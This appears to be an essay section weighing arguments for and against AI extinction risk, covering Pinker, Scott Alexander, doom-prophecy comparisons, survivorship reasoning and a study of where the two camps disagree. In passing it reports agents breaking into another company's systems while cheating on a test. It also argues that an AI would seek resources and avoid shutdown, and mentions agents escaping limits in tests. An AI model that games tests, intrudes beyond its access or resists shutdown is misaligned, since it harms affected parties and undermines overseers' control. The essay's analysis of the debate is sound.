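Pinker has long argued that the case that AI poses an extinction risk is badly reasoned. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him describing it as a chain of abstract reasoning with one dubious assumption after another. Long chains are weak. If five independent steps each have a 50 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 3 percent. But 3 percent is three times the risk that Jones used to justify large spending on safety. The steps may also depend on one another, and a catastrophe could happen in more than one way.

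Pinker also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing past the human level. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies that, by the same reasoning, no machine could be bigger than a person. A snake is longer but thinner than a person, yet a cruise ship is bigger than both. Alexander cites research in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores, and recalls that Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, each time shortly before models improved. Pinker is still right that any mind must learn about the world by observation and experiment, which is a reason to expect delays but does not set a limit at the human level.

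Pinker's best-known objection is that people confuse intelligence with "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* reply that the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't require this desire, because more money and computing power would help a system pursue almost any goal, and being switched off would stop it. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 did harm while trying to cheat on a test, with no apparent wish to rule anyone, although that harm was far less serious than human extinction.

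By September 2026 Pinker had admitted that he underestimated language models and the recklessness of the companies releasing them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his open letter to Alexander. He still thinks the risk of extinction is exaggerated, but he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents seriously, and wants careful engineering with independent oversight. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent and wants an international agreement to slow development. They seem to disagree more about slowing development than about inspecting AI developers.

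Other sceptics point out that AI may protect humanity. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine, and that AI might help against asteroids too. Asteroids are a weak example, since the chance of an impact that would kill a quarter of humanity is roughly 1 in 5,000 per century. Vaccines are a better example, but people would have to make and distribute them faster than the virus spread.

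### Prophecy, publicity and panic

Many writers compare warnings about AI to religious prophecy, in which a small group foresees the approaching end of the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier predictions of doom, and observes that civilisation is still here. The comparison may help explain why such ideas spread, and it is a reason not to treat the number of believers as evidence. But it can't show that a particular warning is false. Nuclear war, for example, is still possible because the weapons still exist. Palladium agrees that each prediction needs to be judged separately.

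Survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody can look back on an extinction. If humanity has faced ten dangers that each had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, its chance of surviving all ten was 35 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the chance of surviving them all was 99 percent. In both cases, anyone alive afterwards would see ten false alarms. Some philosophers conclude that such a record is no evidence about the risk. Others treat it as ordinary evidence, but even then it favours the lower risk by less than three to one. This problem doesn't apply to Ehrlich's forecast, because billions of people would have survived the famines he predicted and could have reported them.

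Another suspicion is that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are so powerful that they are dangerous, and that journalists defer to insiders while ignoring outside critics. But *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* notes that researchers have been quitting over these fears for years, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023. Warnings also cause trouble for the companies. After Meta's chief AI officer warned about superintelligence, a congresswoman called for a pause and a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Prospect's complaint about deference to insiders is harder to answer, because people who choose to work on advanced AI probably already believed it was powerful.

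In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a recurring pattern of alarm about new technologies. In 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Similar worries followed about television, video games and social media. In Orben's account, a new technology alarms the public, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory from the previous panic to build on. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and attention moves on.

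Worries about children's friendships with chatbots fit this pattern well, but fears of losing control over AI fit it less well because people didn't fear that radios might act on their own. Part of Orben's argument is also that research is slow. If evidence usually arrives too late, governments have a reason to start collecting it earlier, whether or not the fear proves justified.

### What the two camps disagree about

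In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the claims on which each pair conflicted. They then picked out the root disagreements, which would remain if the others were settled.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
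|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, agree that extinction is unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good systems to counter bad ones, as spam filters stop junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but not from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, like LeCun's, depends on having time to correct mistakes.

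The percentages are less reliable than they look, because three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated claim that the AI models had to infer, and podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts. But Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months and also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. If that is right, evidence about how AI systems fail, and whether people can recover from those failures, should help more than appeals to conscience.

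### Calling opponents biased

People who favor precaution and people who doubt alarms both often try to explain why their opponents are wrong before showing that they are. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to precaution to vested interests and to scientists too attached to conventional ideas. Hansen and Tickner suggest that industry groups' "manufacturing doubt" partly explains why so many alarms were wrongly called false. Writers who compare AI researchers to prophets do the same to those who raise alarms, and almost any bias can be used to explain away either side's views.

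| Supposed bias | Against people who warn about AI | Against people who are calm about it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Films make killer robots easy to imagine | No past extinction comes to mind |
| Money | Fear advertises a powerful product | Developers profit if nobody regulates them |
| Group loyalty | They share friends and funders | They want to look sensible to colleagues |
| Comfort | They enjoy feeling important | They would rather not be afraid |

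The writer C. S. Lewis called this habit "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy who learned that he could win arguments by assuming his opponent was wrong and explaining what had led him to the mistake. A motive is still relevant when outsiders have to decide how far to trust a claim they can't check. It also helps to explain an error that has already been found, as Supran and colleagues found one by comparing Exxon's public statements with its scientists' forecasts. DuPont had a motive for doubting the theory of ozone loss, and the chemists who proposed it stood to become famous, but neither motive was evidence of how much ozone was left.

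Simon and Ehrlich at least agreed in advance what would decide their bet. AI sceptics and worriers could bet on whether AI agents keep escaping their limits in tests after developers improve the safeguards, or on other near-term events, though not on human extinction, since nobody could collect.
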